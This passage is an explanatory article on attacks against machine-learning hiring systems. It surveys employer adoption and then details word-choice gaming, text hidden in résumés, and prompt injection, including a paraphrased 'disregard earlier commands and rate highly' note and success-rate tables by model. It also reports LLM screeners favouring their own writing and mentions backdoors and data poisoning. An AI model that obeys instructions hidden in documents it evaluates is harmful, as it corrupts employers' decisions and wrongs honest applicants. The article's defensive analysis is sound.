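# Security of machine-learning hiring systems against manipulation and data attacks

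## How do hiring systems use machine learning, and where can they be attacked?

A hiring system is software that uses a machine-learning model to parse, score, rank or reject job applicants. The model learns from many past applications and the decisions that followed which features tend to go with a favourable decision, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Hiring systems usually work inside or alongside an applicant tracking system (ATS), the database and workflow software employers use to receive and sort applications. Some use a large language model, which is trained on text, to read a job description and a résumé and return a verdict, score or ranking.

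Because a hiring system's output affects who gets an interview, people try to influence it. Some applicants hide text in their résumés that only the software will read. Someone with access to the training data could corrupt it, and an outsider could try to copy the model or recover the personal data it was trained on. Researchers call the study of such attacks, in any industry, adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of a reference vocabulary for the field published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy covers AI systems in general, so applying it to recruitment means matching its categories to the points where someone can tamper with an application or with the software that reads it.

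### How many employers use them

Estimates of the share of American employers that use machine learning in hiring range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. Much of the variation seems to come from who made the estimate and what they counted.

SHRM, the US professional association for human resources, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. 39% said their HR function had adopted AI, and 27% reported using it in recruiting. The 27% covers every recruiting use, including interview scheduling and job advertising, so the share that lets a model screen applicants is probably lower. Among the largest organisations, 60% used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. Large employers also receive more applications, so the share of applications that a model processes is probably higher than the share of employers that use one. A later SHRM recap (2026) lists seven recruiting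 uses among the ten most common HR uses of AI, including résumé screening and candidate matching.

Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go* reports that 39% of participating North American employers in its 2025 benchmark said they used AI to screen, match or rank applications. In the previous two years, most participants had said they didn't screen with AI. The figure jumped when the survey asked about specific kinds of tools, perhaps because some employers did not think of the matching feature in their applicant tracking system as AI screening. Survale is a vendor and employers choose whether to take part, so the sample may well overrepresent employers keen on AI.

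Companies that sell résumé help report much higher figures than SHRM does. Resume Genius (2026) polled 1,500 US hiring managers and team members and found that 87% used AI in recruitment and 58% used it to screen résumés. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* (2025) describes a Resume.org poll in which 57% of companies used AI to support hiring. Of those, 79% used it to review résumés, or about 45% of all companies polled. Firms whose customers worry about screening software have a reason to publish large figures, so SHRM's are the better guide.

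German figures are lower. Bitkom's *Die Bewerbung läuft fast überall schon digital* (2025), a release from the digital industry's association, reports that AI hardly features in recruiting, with 4% of companies having a chatbot for applicants. The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, which draws on a 2025 survey, found that 18% of establishments regularly used AI of any kind in HR work and another 7% were running pilots. That survey may overstate use, since 62% of its establishments had at least one AI application in regular use, whereas data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, gives 20.0% for businesses across the Union in 2025. Much of what firms count as AI in recruiting also does not process applicants' documents. Among German firms that use AI in recruiting, Randstad (2025) found that 70% use it to write job advertisements and 55% to place them.

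The evidence, read cautiously, suggests that a substantial minority of American employers, and a larger share of the big ones, use a machine-learning model at some point before an applicant reaches a recruiter.

### One application, from upload to decision

The process starts when a recruiter or hiring manager writes a job description, which the software later compares applicants with. An insider can favour a friend or shut out a colleague by adding or removing a single requirement, without tampering with the model. Applicants can't edit the description, but they can read it, so they know much of what the software will compare them with.

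The résumé comes next, usually as a PDF or a word-processor file, and the applicant controls everything in it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, worked with nearly 200,000 real résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ. They assume an attacker who can set the position, font, colour and layering of every piece of text in the file. A recruiter sees only the displayed page, but a text-extraction program can also collect characters that don't show up there because they are in the background colour, in a tiny font, beyond the page edge, or on a layer that the viewer does not display. The model can therefore receive sentences that no recruiter will see.

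A parser then sorts the extracted text into structured fields such as employers, dates, degrees and skills. Applicants can influence this step through layout and wording, and an unusual layout can hurt an honest applicant if the parser puts a job title in the wrong field. Staff with access to the ATS can edit the record itself. Vassilev and colleagues would treat a break-in at this point as ordinary cybersecurity, outside their taxonomy.

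Once the fields are filled in, the system compares the résumé with the job description. Older methods look for shared keywords. Newer ones turn each text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and measure the distance between the two embeddings. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The applicant chooses the résumé's words, the vendor chooses the comparison method, and the employer may be able to set the cut-off.

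Some systems then use a language model to assess the applicant. The software combines instructions, the job description and the résumé text into a single input. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many language-model vulnerabilities to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website runs text typed into a form as a database command. A résumé is supposed to be data, but nothing in the input format stops the model from following an instruction written in it. The vendor, which writes the system's instructions, can also influence the assessment, and so can the company that built the underlying model, which is often a third party. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which malicious behaviour planted in such a model survived further training by a downstream developer.

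The system ranks applicants by score, and a recruiter with four hundred applications may read only the top of the list. An applicant who gains ten places pushes ten others down by one place each, even though their scores haven't changed.

Interviews may follow, and software now conducts or scores some of them. In the Resume.org poll, 34% of the companies that use AI in hiring used it for interviews, compared with 79% for résumé review. McKelvey Connect's *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (2025), a careers page at Washington University in St. Louis, quotes an observer who says AI interviews "are still finding their footing". Applicants control their answers and, in a remote interview, also the camera, the microphone and any other software running on the computer.

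A person is then supposed to decide. Most employers that work with Survale stress that humans make the final hiring decisions, but this doesn't show whether anyone reviews the rejections. In a survey that HR Dive covered, only 26% of companies required human oversight of every rejection. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of hiring managers say AI rejects applicants before any person reviews them, but this appears to be the same MyPerfectResume poll, so the same caution applies. If nobody reviews rejections, nobody will notice when a manipulated score pushes a stronger candidate below the cut-off or a defence wrongly rejects one.

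Finally, some hiring products may have a feedback loop, in which the vendor retrains the model on recruiters' decisions. Each application becomes a training record, so applicants write part of the training data. The recruiter's invitation or rejection becomes the record's label, the answer the model should learn to give. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022), a survey of deployed systems across industries, lists feedback loops among the things operators have to monitor, and data poisoning and model stealing among the security concerns.

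### The classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They treat predictive AI, which assigns labels or scores, separately from generative AI, which produces text or images. A language model that ranks résumés is a generative model doing a predictive job, so it is exposed to attacks on both types of system.

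Two classes of attack target a trained model. **Evasion** means changing the input so that the model gives the output the attacker wants. **Prompt injection** applies to language models and means placing text in the material a model reads to steer it away from its assigned task. NIST distinguishes direct injection, by the system's own user, from indirect injection, by someone who controls a document the system will read. In hiring, the user is the recruiter, so an injection in a résumé is indirect. Zhang and colleagues further divide prompt injection into *instruction injection*, which tells the model what to do or decide, and *data injection*, which adds hidden skills, experience or other hiring-related content but no commands. Data injection could also be classed as evasion. The distinction matters mainly to defenders, because a filter that looks for commands will miss a hidden list of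 skills.

Other attacks happen during training. **Data poisoning** means adding or altering training records so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. It may make the model worse for everyone or affect only a few chosen cases. A **backdoor** is a learned response that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as an odd phrase in the skills section. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input. In a hiring system that retrains on its own applications, an applicant normally supplies both, but doesn't control the labels. If the recruiter rejects a poisoned résumé, it teaches the model to reject, unless the attacker has designed the record to work with whatever honest label it gets, which NIST calls clean-label poisoning.

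The remaining classes of attack try to obtain information. In **model extraction**, an attacker builds a working copy of a model from its answers to chosen inputs. In **membership inference**, an attacker uses a model's behaviour to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. That would be a small leak in many settings, but if the model was trained on one company's applicants, it could reveal to someone's current employer that they applied there.

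In each of these attacks, the attacker may know more or less about the system. A **white-box** attacker knows the model's internals, including its architecture and training data. Researchers assume this mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case. A **black-box** attacker can only observe outputs, and various gray-box assumptions fall in between. The applicant Zhang and colleagues describe knows that employers use automated screening but can neither see the system nor send it test queries, and so is worse off than the usual black-box attacker. Each application yields only one answer, perhaps weeks later. The applicant can instead practice on a publicly available language model and hope that what works there also works on the employer's.

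### Who would attack, and why

The attackers for whom there is direct evidence are applicants who want to rank higher. Zhang and colleagues found hidden injected text in roughly 1% of the résumés they examined. In NIST's terms, this is an integrity violation, in which an attacker forces the system to produce the output they want instead of the one its operator intended.

The threat from rivals and insiders is more of an inference, based on who has access to what. Someone who wants a particular applicant ranked lower would also be seeking an integrity violation, but a rival can rarely alter another applicant's file, so the realistic routes are indirect, such as submitting extra applications to crowd the list. Insiders have better routes. A recruiter can mislabel past decisions, an administrator can edit records, and an engineer at the vendor can change the language model's instructions.

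An outsider may attack a hiring system for reasons unrelated to any vacancy. A competing vendor could want to steal the model, and a criminal could want to steal applicants' names, addresses and work histories. NIST classifies both kinds of theft as privacy compromises. A third general attacker goal in NIST's classification, availability breakdown, would here mean stopping the system from processing applications on time, for instance by planting text that makes a language model carry out a long and useless task.

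### What makes hiring different

Hiring systems judge applicants using untrusted documents that the applicants supply themselves. Spam filters, which were among the first targets of poisoning research, similarly judge messages written by spammers. But every applicant wants a better score, whereas most people who send email aren't spammers. An applicant can try to manipulate the system with an ordinary PDF editor and some patience.

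A deeper difficulty is defining a wrong answer. The standard definition of an adversarial example assumes that the correct answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. A stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign, so a model that reads it as a speed limit sign has made a mistake. In hiring, a small change to a résumé can change the correct score. An applicant who adds a programming language should score higher if they know it and the same as before if they don't, but the résumé is identical in both cases. Even with all the facts, two competent recruiters may disagree about which candidate is better, so a tester often has no agreed ranking against which to measure the damage.

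Defences can also introduce errors. Vassilev and colleagues note that a system built to resist attack may be less accurate and treat groups less fairly. In hiring, a defence can cause an honest applicant to be rejected, which is more serious than a spam filter losing a message, and the applicant will probably never learn the reason.

### Tailoring, concealment and fabrication

Employers, applicants and researchers often use "gaming the system" to mean three different things. Asking whether a statement is true and whether the human reader can see it helps to tell them apart.

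An applicant can tailor a résumé, conceal text in it or fabricate claims. A nurse tailors hers if she replaces the brand name of the records software she used at her last hospital with "electronic health records", the term in the job advertisement. The claim is true and visible, and careers advisers recommended tailoring long before software read résumés. If she also pastes the advertisement's whole list of skills into the footer in white type, that is concealment, even if she has every skill, because the model receives text that the recruiter can't see. Claiming a certificate she never earned is fabrication, even in visible type. Hidden text that is also false is both concealment and fabrication. A hidden command to the model is concealment too, although a command is neither true nor false.

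Concealment, fabrication and tailoring call for different remedies. Software can detect concealed text by looking for a mismatch between the visible page and the extracted text. Fabrication in visible text leaves no such mismatch. A program that only compares words can't distinguish a nurse who has the experience from one who copied the phrase, because both submit the same text, so someone has to call the hospital or check the register. Tailoring needs no remedy, though opinion is less settled when a language model does the rewriting. In Randstad's survey, 55% of companies took a critical view of applications that were obviously AI-made but said they would consider them anyway.

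## How can an applicant raise a match score by choosing words?

Software that matches résumés to job descriptions often turns both texts into vectors (lists of numbers) and measures how similar they are. Applicants write the résumé and can read the job description, so they can partly control the score without hidden text or false claims. How much control they have depends on how the software builds the vectors.

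### Counting words

The simplest method gives each word its own position in the vector and records there how often the word occurs. Raw counts give too much influence to words like "team", which appear in nearly every résumé and so do little to distinguish applicants. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying each count by a weight that is larger for rarer words. A common form of the weight is log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. In a pool of 100 résumés, a word found in 90 of them gets a weight of about 0.1 and a word found in five gets about 3.0, so one mention of the rarer word counts as much as nearly thirty mentions of the common one.

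The software then computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of that vector's squared entries. Dividing by the lengths stops a résumé from scoring well just because it is long. With word counts, the result runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions).

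This example uses a vocabulary of five terms (SQL, Python, forecasting, dashboards and payroll) and leaves out the TF-IDF weights to keep the arithmetic short. A job description that mentions the first four terms once each has the vector (1,1,1,1,0). An applicant whose résumé mentions SQL, Python and payroll once each has the vector (1,1,0,0,1). The dot product is 2 and the vectors' lengths are 2 and √3, so the similarity is 2/(2√3), or about 0.577.

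| Edit to the résumé | Résumé vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1,1,0,0,1) | 0.577 |
| Add "forecasting" | (1,1,1,0,1) | 0.750 |
| Delete "payroll" | (1,1,0,0,0) | 0.707 |
| Mention SQL twice | (2,1,0,0,1) | 0.612 |
| Mention SQL five times | (5,1,0,0,1) | 0.577 |

Adding a job term that the résumé lacks raises the score most. Repeating a term that is already there works poorly because it lengthens the résumé vector as well as raising the dot product. The second mention of SQL raises the score slightly, the fifth returns it to its original value, and further mentions lower it towards 0.5. Deleting the payroll experience also raises the score, because this formula lowers the score for anything in the résumé that the job description doesn't mention. It therefore penalises honest applicants with varied careers.

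### Searching for the words that matter

No position in an embedding stands for a single word, and a résumé can match a job description without sharing its vocabulary. The software can compare embeddings with the same cosine formula, but adding one word changes many of the numbers at once, by amounts that depend on the rest of the résumé. The applicant can therefore no longer work out from the job description how a word will affect the score, and can only find out by adding it and scoring the résumé again.

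In an early study, *Attacks against Ranking Algorithms with Text Embeddings*, Samadi, Banerjee and Nilizadeh (2021) automated that trial and error. They collected 100 real computer-science résumés from LinkedIn, GitHub and personal websites, and randomly picked 50 of the more than 10,000 job descriptions they had scraped from Indeed. They also built the ranking software, which computed each résumé's cosine similarity with the job description and ranked the résumés by that score. One version used TF-IDF, and the other used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a publicly available model that turns a text into 512 numbers.

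The attack starts with a two-phase search. The applicant first deletes one word at a time from the job description and measures how similar the shortened version is to the original. A large drop in similarity means that the word strongly affects the description's position in the embedding space. The applicant then adds the fifty most influential words to their own résumé, one at a time, and sorts them by how much each one raises the match score. The second phase is needed because a word that helps one résumé may do little for another that already covers the subject. The applicant is then supposed to choose words from the sorted list that reflect their real skills. The attack doesn't require access to other people's résumés, but in this white-box version the applicant must know which embedding method the employer uses.

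Samadi and colleagues tested every combination of résumé and job, adding between one and fifty words or phrases to one résumé and leaving its 99 competitors unchanged. The altered résumé rose by an average of 16 places against the sentence encoder and about 25 against TF-IDF. These averages probably pool small and large additions, since adding ten well-chosen single words raised the résumé 48 places against TF-IDF and 12 against the encoder. The larger gain against TF-IDF makes sense because its vectors have a position for each missing word, while embeddings don't.

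Against the encoder, ten two-word phrases gained 21 places and ten three-word phrases gained 25, compared with the 12 for single words. Samadi and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's sensitivity to word order and context. Some of the difference must also come from the number of words added, since ten three-word phrases add thirty words. Twenty single words gained 18 places, not far below the 21 for ten two-word phrases, which add the same number of words. Twenty two-word phrases gained about 30 places, but fifty gained about 28. Against TF-IDF, single words did best, as one would expect from a method that ignores context.

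The main reason to discount these figures is that the program added the top-ranked words whether or not the person had the skills. A truthful applicant could add only the words that describe things they have done, so the gains are closer to what a lying applicant could achieve than to what a truthful one could.

### Attacking without knowing the method

The same study includes a black-box attack, in which the attacker can only submit résumés and see the results. Samadi and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which words to add to a résumé. The network learns the system's behaviour from its outputs, which is close to copying the model.

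The first attack was on a system that accepted or rejected résumés by a simple rule, such as whether the word "python" appeared. It raised the acceptance rate from 20% to about 100%. This is a weak test because the network only had to find a simple rule in a vocabulary of 20 common words.

The second target was the ranking system with the sentence encoder. A neural network needs many examples, so the researchers made 10,000 résumés by joining the top half of each real one to the bottom half of another. After they added the fifty words the network suggested, more than 200 résumés rose by over 400 places, and more than 400 others rose by 150 to 200. The list was much longer than the one used for the earlier figure of 16 places. If it held all 10,000 spliced résumés, 400 places is 4% of it.

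It is also doubtful that this second attack should be called black-box. The researchers trained the network on the best fifty words for each résumé, which they found using the white-box search, and that search uses the encoder directly. An outsider would have had to find those words by querying the employer's system thousands of times while the pool of competitors stayed fixed. Job applicants can't do that, though they could run the white-box search at home on a public encoder. The study doesn't measure how well words chosen for one encoder work on another, which is what such an applicant would most want to know.

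### How later systems differ

The 2021 ranking software only compared two vectors. Current products often add a language model, which doesn't always replace the vector comparison. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) tests a pipeline informed by interviews with several companies that use language models in hiring. An embedding model first retrieves the résumés closest to the job post, and a language model then summarizes résumés for the recruiter. A word search should still help an applicant pass the first stage of such a system, and only résumés that pass it reach the language model.

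Other tools use a language model to judge applicants. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, describe products that extract skills and job histories, or that check each applicant against qualifications a recruiter has approved. They tested four language models on 210 résumés and 14 job roles, asking for verdicts in six forms, including a yes or no, a numerical score and a ranking. Scores generally tracked real differences in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts did, and when a model compared two résumés, its choice depended partly on which one came first. The effect of rewording a résumé may therefore depend on how the tool is set up, which the applicant can't see.

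A language model can recognise a skill from a description of the work, so copying the job description's vocabulary helps much less, but the model's score can still change with the presentation. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates across 17 occupations and produced each one's résumé in five forms: plain bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and text disordered as if by a bad file conversion. An automatic check removed versions that altered the facts. Six small open models then scored every résumé separately. When both résumés in a pair switched from bullet points to another form, the higher-scoring candidate changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, compared with 5.2% for TF-IDF.

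This result doesn't favour TF-IDF, because Chen and Xiao deliberately kept many of the key phrases in all five forms, which gave a word counter little to react to. TF-IDF also put the stronger candidate first in only 47.6% of the pairs where one was stronger, against 78.1% for the best language model. The reversals don't show applicants how to outrank a competitor either. Both candidates changed form together, and a tie that became a narrow preference counted as a change, so the experiment mostly measures how noisy the scores are. The language models had at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, which may do better.

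*RecruitBench*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Sood, is one small test of a stronger model against keyword stuffing. It uses 1,594 real candidates whom recruiters had submitted for 18 startup jobs, with records of who reached an interview. The main measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen candidate who got an interview scores above a randomly chosen one who didn't, so random scoring would get about 0.5. TF-IDF scored 0.483, and a keyword ruleset of the kind found in applicant tracking systems scored 0.545. GPT-5.2 scored 0.620 with a plain prompt and 0.685 with its best combination of extra information about the job. Recruiters had already picked these candidates as plausible, which probably left few differences for keyword matching to detect, so it might do better on unscreened applications.

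For the stress test, Sood had a language model write 26 artificial résumés. Seven were "adversarial", but only one of those used keyword stuffing, a long list of skills with no evidence behind it. All four GPT-5.2 set-ups rejected all seven. This is encouraging but very limited evidence, since some of the other six, such as the résumé of a person with seven jobs in six years, aren't attacks on software at all. Sood reports no stress-test results for the keyword methods, so we can't tell whether the stuffed résumé would have fooled even a simple system. The stuffing was also crude. A résumé that works the same skills into believable descriptions of past jobs would be harder to detect, and language models are good at writing those.

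### Letting a language model do the rewriting

An applicant can ask a chatbot to rewrite the whole résumé instead of choosing words one by one. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, measured how this affects scores from Resume Matcher, an open-source matching program. They took 50 résumés from people in the right occupation for a job and 50 from people in a different one, and asked various language models to improve them. The prompt didn't mention the job and forbade adding new facts. For a product manager post at DoorDash, rewriting by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3 raised the unqualified group's scores until they were indistinguishable from those of qualified people who had not used a model. Cheaper models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo made no significant difference on average, and some résumés scored lower after rewriting.

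The researchers read only a sample of the rewritten résumés for invented facts. They found none, but the other résumés could contain a few. If the sample is representative, the program gave a good deal of credit for style.

A second rewrite added little to the first, so Cohen and colleagues propose that the employer's software rewrite every résumé it receives and consider both versions. Applicants who already used a good model gain almost nothing from the extra rewrite, while the others catch up, which reduces the effect of unequal access to better tools. The researchers prove that the scheme improves both accuracy and fairness for an employer that wants to accept as many qualified people as possible and no unqualified ones, though few employers could meet the second condition exactly.

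Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a language model that scores résumés favours those it wrote itself. They used 2,245 résumés that people had posted on LiveCareer, a résumé-building site, before language models were in wide use. Each of nine models read a résumé with its opening summary removed and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The same model then picked the stronger of the human summary and its own, shown in random order without the rest of the résumé or any job description.

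Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries. Because a model might write better than most applicants, Xu and colleagues used a regression to adjust for length, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. After that adjustment, the five larger models still showed a bias of 67% to 82%. This percentage is how often the model picks its own text minus how often it picks the human's. GPT-4o's bias of 82% means it would choose its own summary in 91 pairs out of 100. Mistral-7B had a bias of 28%, and the smallest model had none. Eighteen human annotators also judged some of the pairs, and the three models tested this way consistently chose their own summaries even where the annotators thought the human one was better.

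This design is flawed because the model wrote its summary after reading the whole résumé, so it could include a degree or a language that the applicant's own summary left out. In one published example, the human summary describes a friendly and outgoing attitude, while GPT-4-turbo's mentions a degree, two languages and customer satisfaction ratings. A sensible reader might prefer the second, and statistical controls for tone and grammar may not fully remove that advantage. Better evidence comes from a follow-up test in which the models only polished the existing summary and were told to keep every fact. The regression coefficients that Xu and colleagues report for that test work out to a bias of roughly 47% to 69% for the same five models, which is smaller than in the first test but still large.

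"Self-preference" may also be the wrong name for much of this effect. When the choice was between two models' summaries, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12% to 15.5% after adjustment, but GPT-4o picked DeepSeek's over its own. So for an applicant screened by GPT-4o, using a capable model seems to matter more than using the employer's model. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

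To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool held five candidates, and each candidate appeared twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the screening model. The model then chose four of the ten versions. Those with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the biggest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The model again saw only summaries, and the work history in a real application would probably weaken the effect.

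Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. Instructing the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut the bias from 79% to 30% in Llama 3.3 but only from 72% to 60% in DeepSeek-V3. Taking a majority vote among the screening model and two much smaller models with little bias cut it to between 23% and 30% in all three screening models tested. The drop in bias may overstate the vote's benefit, because two models voting at random would halve the main model's bias and also its preference for better candidates. The study didn't check whether the panel could still distinguish strong applicants from weak ones, which an employer should do before adopting it.

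### Is true but optimised wording an attack?

Choosing words to raise a match score fits the definition of evasion, whether or not the wording is true. Samadi and colleagues call their applicant an adversary even though they assume that applicants can't claim skills they lack. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) go further and count subtle self-promotional text as prompt injection if it adds no new qualifications and is meant to influence the model. The argument for this view is that the employer wants to rank people by ability. Someone who climbs 16 places by rewording a résumé hasn't become any more able, and the 16 people they passed are worse off even if every word is true.

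The opposing view is that an employer who publishes requirements is asking applicants to respond to them. Suppose the applicant in the worked example has done forecasting for years but forgot to say so. Then 0.577 was the wrong score, and adding the word corrected it. The recruiter can also see the word and ask about it at interview. On this view, when two accurate descriptions of the same career get different scores, the software is at fault. Baxi and colleagues' definition would also cover much ordinary résumé writing, and it depends on the writer's intention, which a filter can't observe.

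The second answer is a more convincing basis for deciding how to treat an applicant, because penalising true and visible wording would penalise people who happen to use words the software scores highly. An employer still has good reason to run the attacker's word search on a system before buying it. If ten well-chosen words can move someone 48 places in a list of 100, the ranking is unreliable even when nobody is trying to cheat.

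## Can text hidden in a résumé change a language model's verdict?

In experiments, hidden text often makes a language model's verdict on an applicant more favorable. The success rate ranges from under 7% to nearly 100%, depending on the model and on what the hidden text claims. These rates are approximate because a model may give different verdicts on the same résumé.

### How hidden text becomes an instruction

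The model receives the employer's instructions, the job description and the résumé as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Headings or special markers can show where the résumé begins, but they are tokens too, and how reliably the model uses them to separate the résumé from the instructions depends on its training. If a sentence in the résumé reads like an instruction from the employer, the model may follow it.

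Barach (2026) states in *ResumeShield* that an attack can succeed only if some of the applicant's text falls in the part of the input that the model treats as instructions. Software that pastes the résumé directly after the employer's instructions, without marking the boundary, meets this condition for every applicant.

The attacker also has to hide the text from any recruiter who opens the file. Barach lists white type and similar tricks, as well as markup comments and metadata fields that don't appear on the page. The chief executive of InnoCaption, a captioning company, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job, according to People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions*, which relays a Business Insider report. It contained instructions for AI systems to disregard earlier commands and rate the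 applicant highly. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* mentions tutorials, templates and online videos on hiding such text.

Text that survives extraction may still not reach the model. Software that reads an image of the page picks up only what a person could see. A parser may drop a command because it fits none of the parser's fields, but keep an invented job. Barach cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that, for this reason, invented qualifications can work more reliably than commands.

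Barach tested attacks on a simulated screener, a short program written to obey any command it found in the instruction region. Attacks on the undefended version were therefore bound to succeed, so the success rates from these tests can't show how often hidden text works on real models.

### Four attacks on real models

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, attacked real models using real career histories. They obtained 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job postings from 14 fields. Because people tend to apply for jobs that roughly suit them, they used an embedding model to match each profile with up to five similar postings. They then drew 150 job-candidate pairs at random, but one analysis covers 463 pairs, so the sample size for each result is a little uncertain.

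Each model read a posting and a profile and returned one of three verdicts: not a match, a potential match or a strong match. Mu and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the verdict rose at least one level above the one the same model had given the unaltered profile. They tried four kinds of hidden text:

- a direct instruction to treat the candidate as a strong match
- keywords taken from the job posting and repeated several times
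- an invented job, with an employer, dates and the skills the posting asks for
- a false notice that the employer has relaxed the requirements, for example by making the job entry-level

They placed each one at the start or end of the profile's "About" section, in a field such as the candidate's name or location, or at the end of the profile. The table gives the success rates without any defence, averaged over these four positions. Some models appear twice because they can run with either more reasoning or less, where reasoning means working through a problem in text before answering.

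| Model and setting | Direct instruction | Keywords | Invented job | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 23.3% | 14.3% | 32.8% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 32.5% | 22.5% | 46.2% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 9.2% | 26.8% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (8B distilled version) | 29.9% | 18.5% | 38.0% | 52.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, low reasoning | 16.2% | 8.5% | 21.3% | 74.1% |
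| GPT-OSS 120B, high reasoning | 11.9% | 7.3% | 28.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

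The false notice about requirements was the most effective attack in nine of the twelve settings. On GPT-4o mini it succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% for keywords. One likely reason is that the candidate's profile comes right after the job's requirements in the input, so a note that updates those requirements looks like a continuation of them. Apart from the heading above the profile, little in the input shows that the applicant wrote the note.

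The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the published template for this attack runs to many lines, while the published example of a direct instruction is a single sentence. The template also contains orders to rate every applicant a strong match, using the software's exact label, which a real applicant wouldn't know. Some of the 97.5% may therefore come from repetition and those extra orders.

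The invented job, which a filter for commands is likely to miss, beat the direct instruction in ten of the twelve settings. Keywords did worst in ten settings, which fits the earlier evidence that copied vocabulary helps less with language models than with word-counting software. Baxi and colleagues found that self-promotion, which is less blatant, could also improve an applicant's ranking without adding any qualifications.

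Mu and colleagues didn't test actual résumé files. They appear to have put the attacks into the profile text with the formatting code that would hide them on a web page, and sometimes with labels describing the content as hidden. Ordinary text extraction from a PDF removes such signs, so a model might be easier to deceive with a real résumé than with these profiles, provided the hidden text gets through extraction and parsing.

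### Reasoning effort and position

Reasoning had the largest effect on GPT-5 Mini, where about 95% of attacks succeeded with minimal reasoning and about 20% with high reasoning. However, Mu and colleagues also describe the prompting as basic at the minimal level and advanced at the high level, so the prompts may have differed too.

Reasoning had much smaller effects on other models. It lowered the average success rate on Qwen3 8B from about 46% to 35%. On GPT-OSS 120B, more reasoning hardly changed the average (30% to 29%) and made the invented job more effective. Even the Qwen comparison is uncertain, because the version without reasoning may have been tested on only 20 candidates. Allowing for rounding, all its figures are multiples of 1.25%, as expected if results for 20 candidates were averaged over four positions.

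Mu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 models are vulnerable because their safety training focuses on whether the output is harmful, and a favourable verdict on a candidate is harmless text. That doesn't explain why GPT-5 Mini resisted most attacks when it reasoned more, since its training was presumably the same at both reasoning levels.

Oddly, GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning also raised its verdict after 93.7% of the keyword attacks, though keywords did little to most other models. Four very different attacks all succeeded against it more than 90% of the time, so the cause may lie partly in its verdicts on the unaltered profiles. Perhaps it rated those profiles unusually low, or sometimes failed to return a usable answer, so almost any later verdict looked like an improvement. Mu and colleagues break down the verdicts on unaltered profiles for only three models, and GPT-5 Mini isn't one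 of them.

The evidence is mixed on where in a résumé an attack works best, so an employer can't protect a system by checking only one part of the document. Mu and colleagues write in one passage that fields such as name and location tend to be the most vulnerable, and in another that the end of the résumé is consistently the most effective place. In their table, attacks in the fields succeeded most often in six settings, those at the end of the résumé in four, and those at the start of the About section in two. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, attacks succeeded 40.7% of the time in the fields and 22.4% at the end. On GPT-4o mini, they succeeded 38.8% of the time in the fields and 50.5% at the end.

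### Candidates whom every annotator rejected

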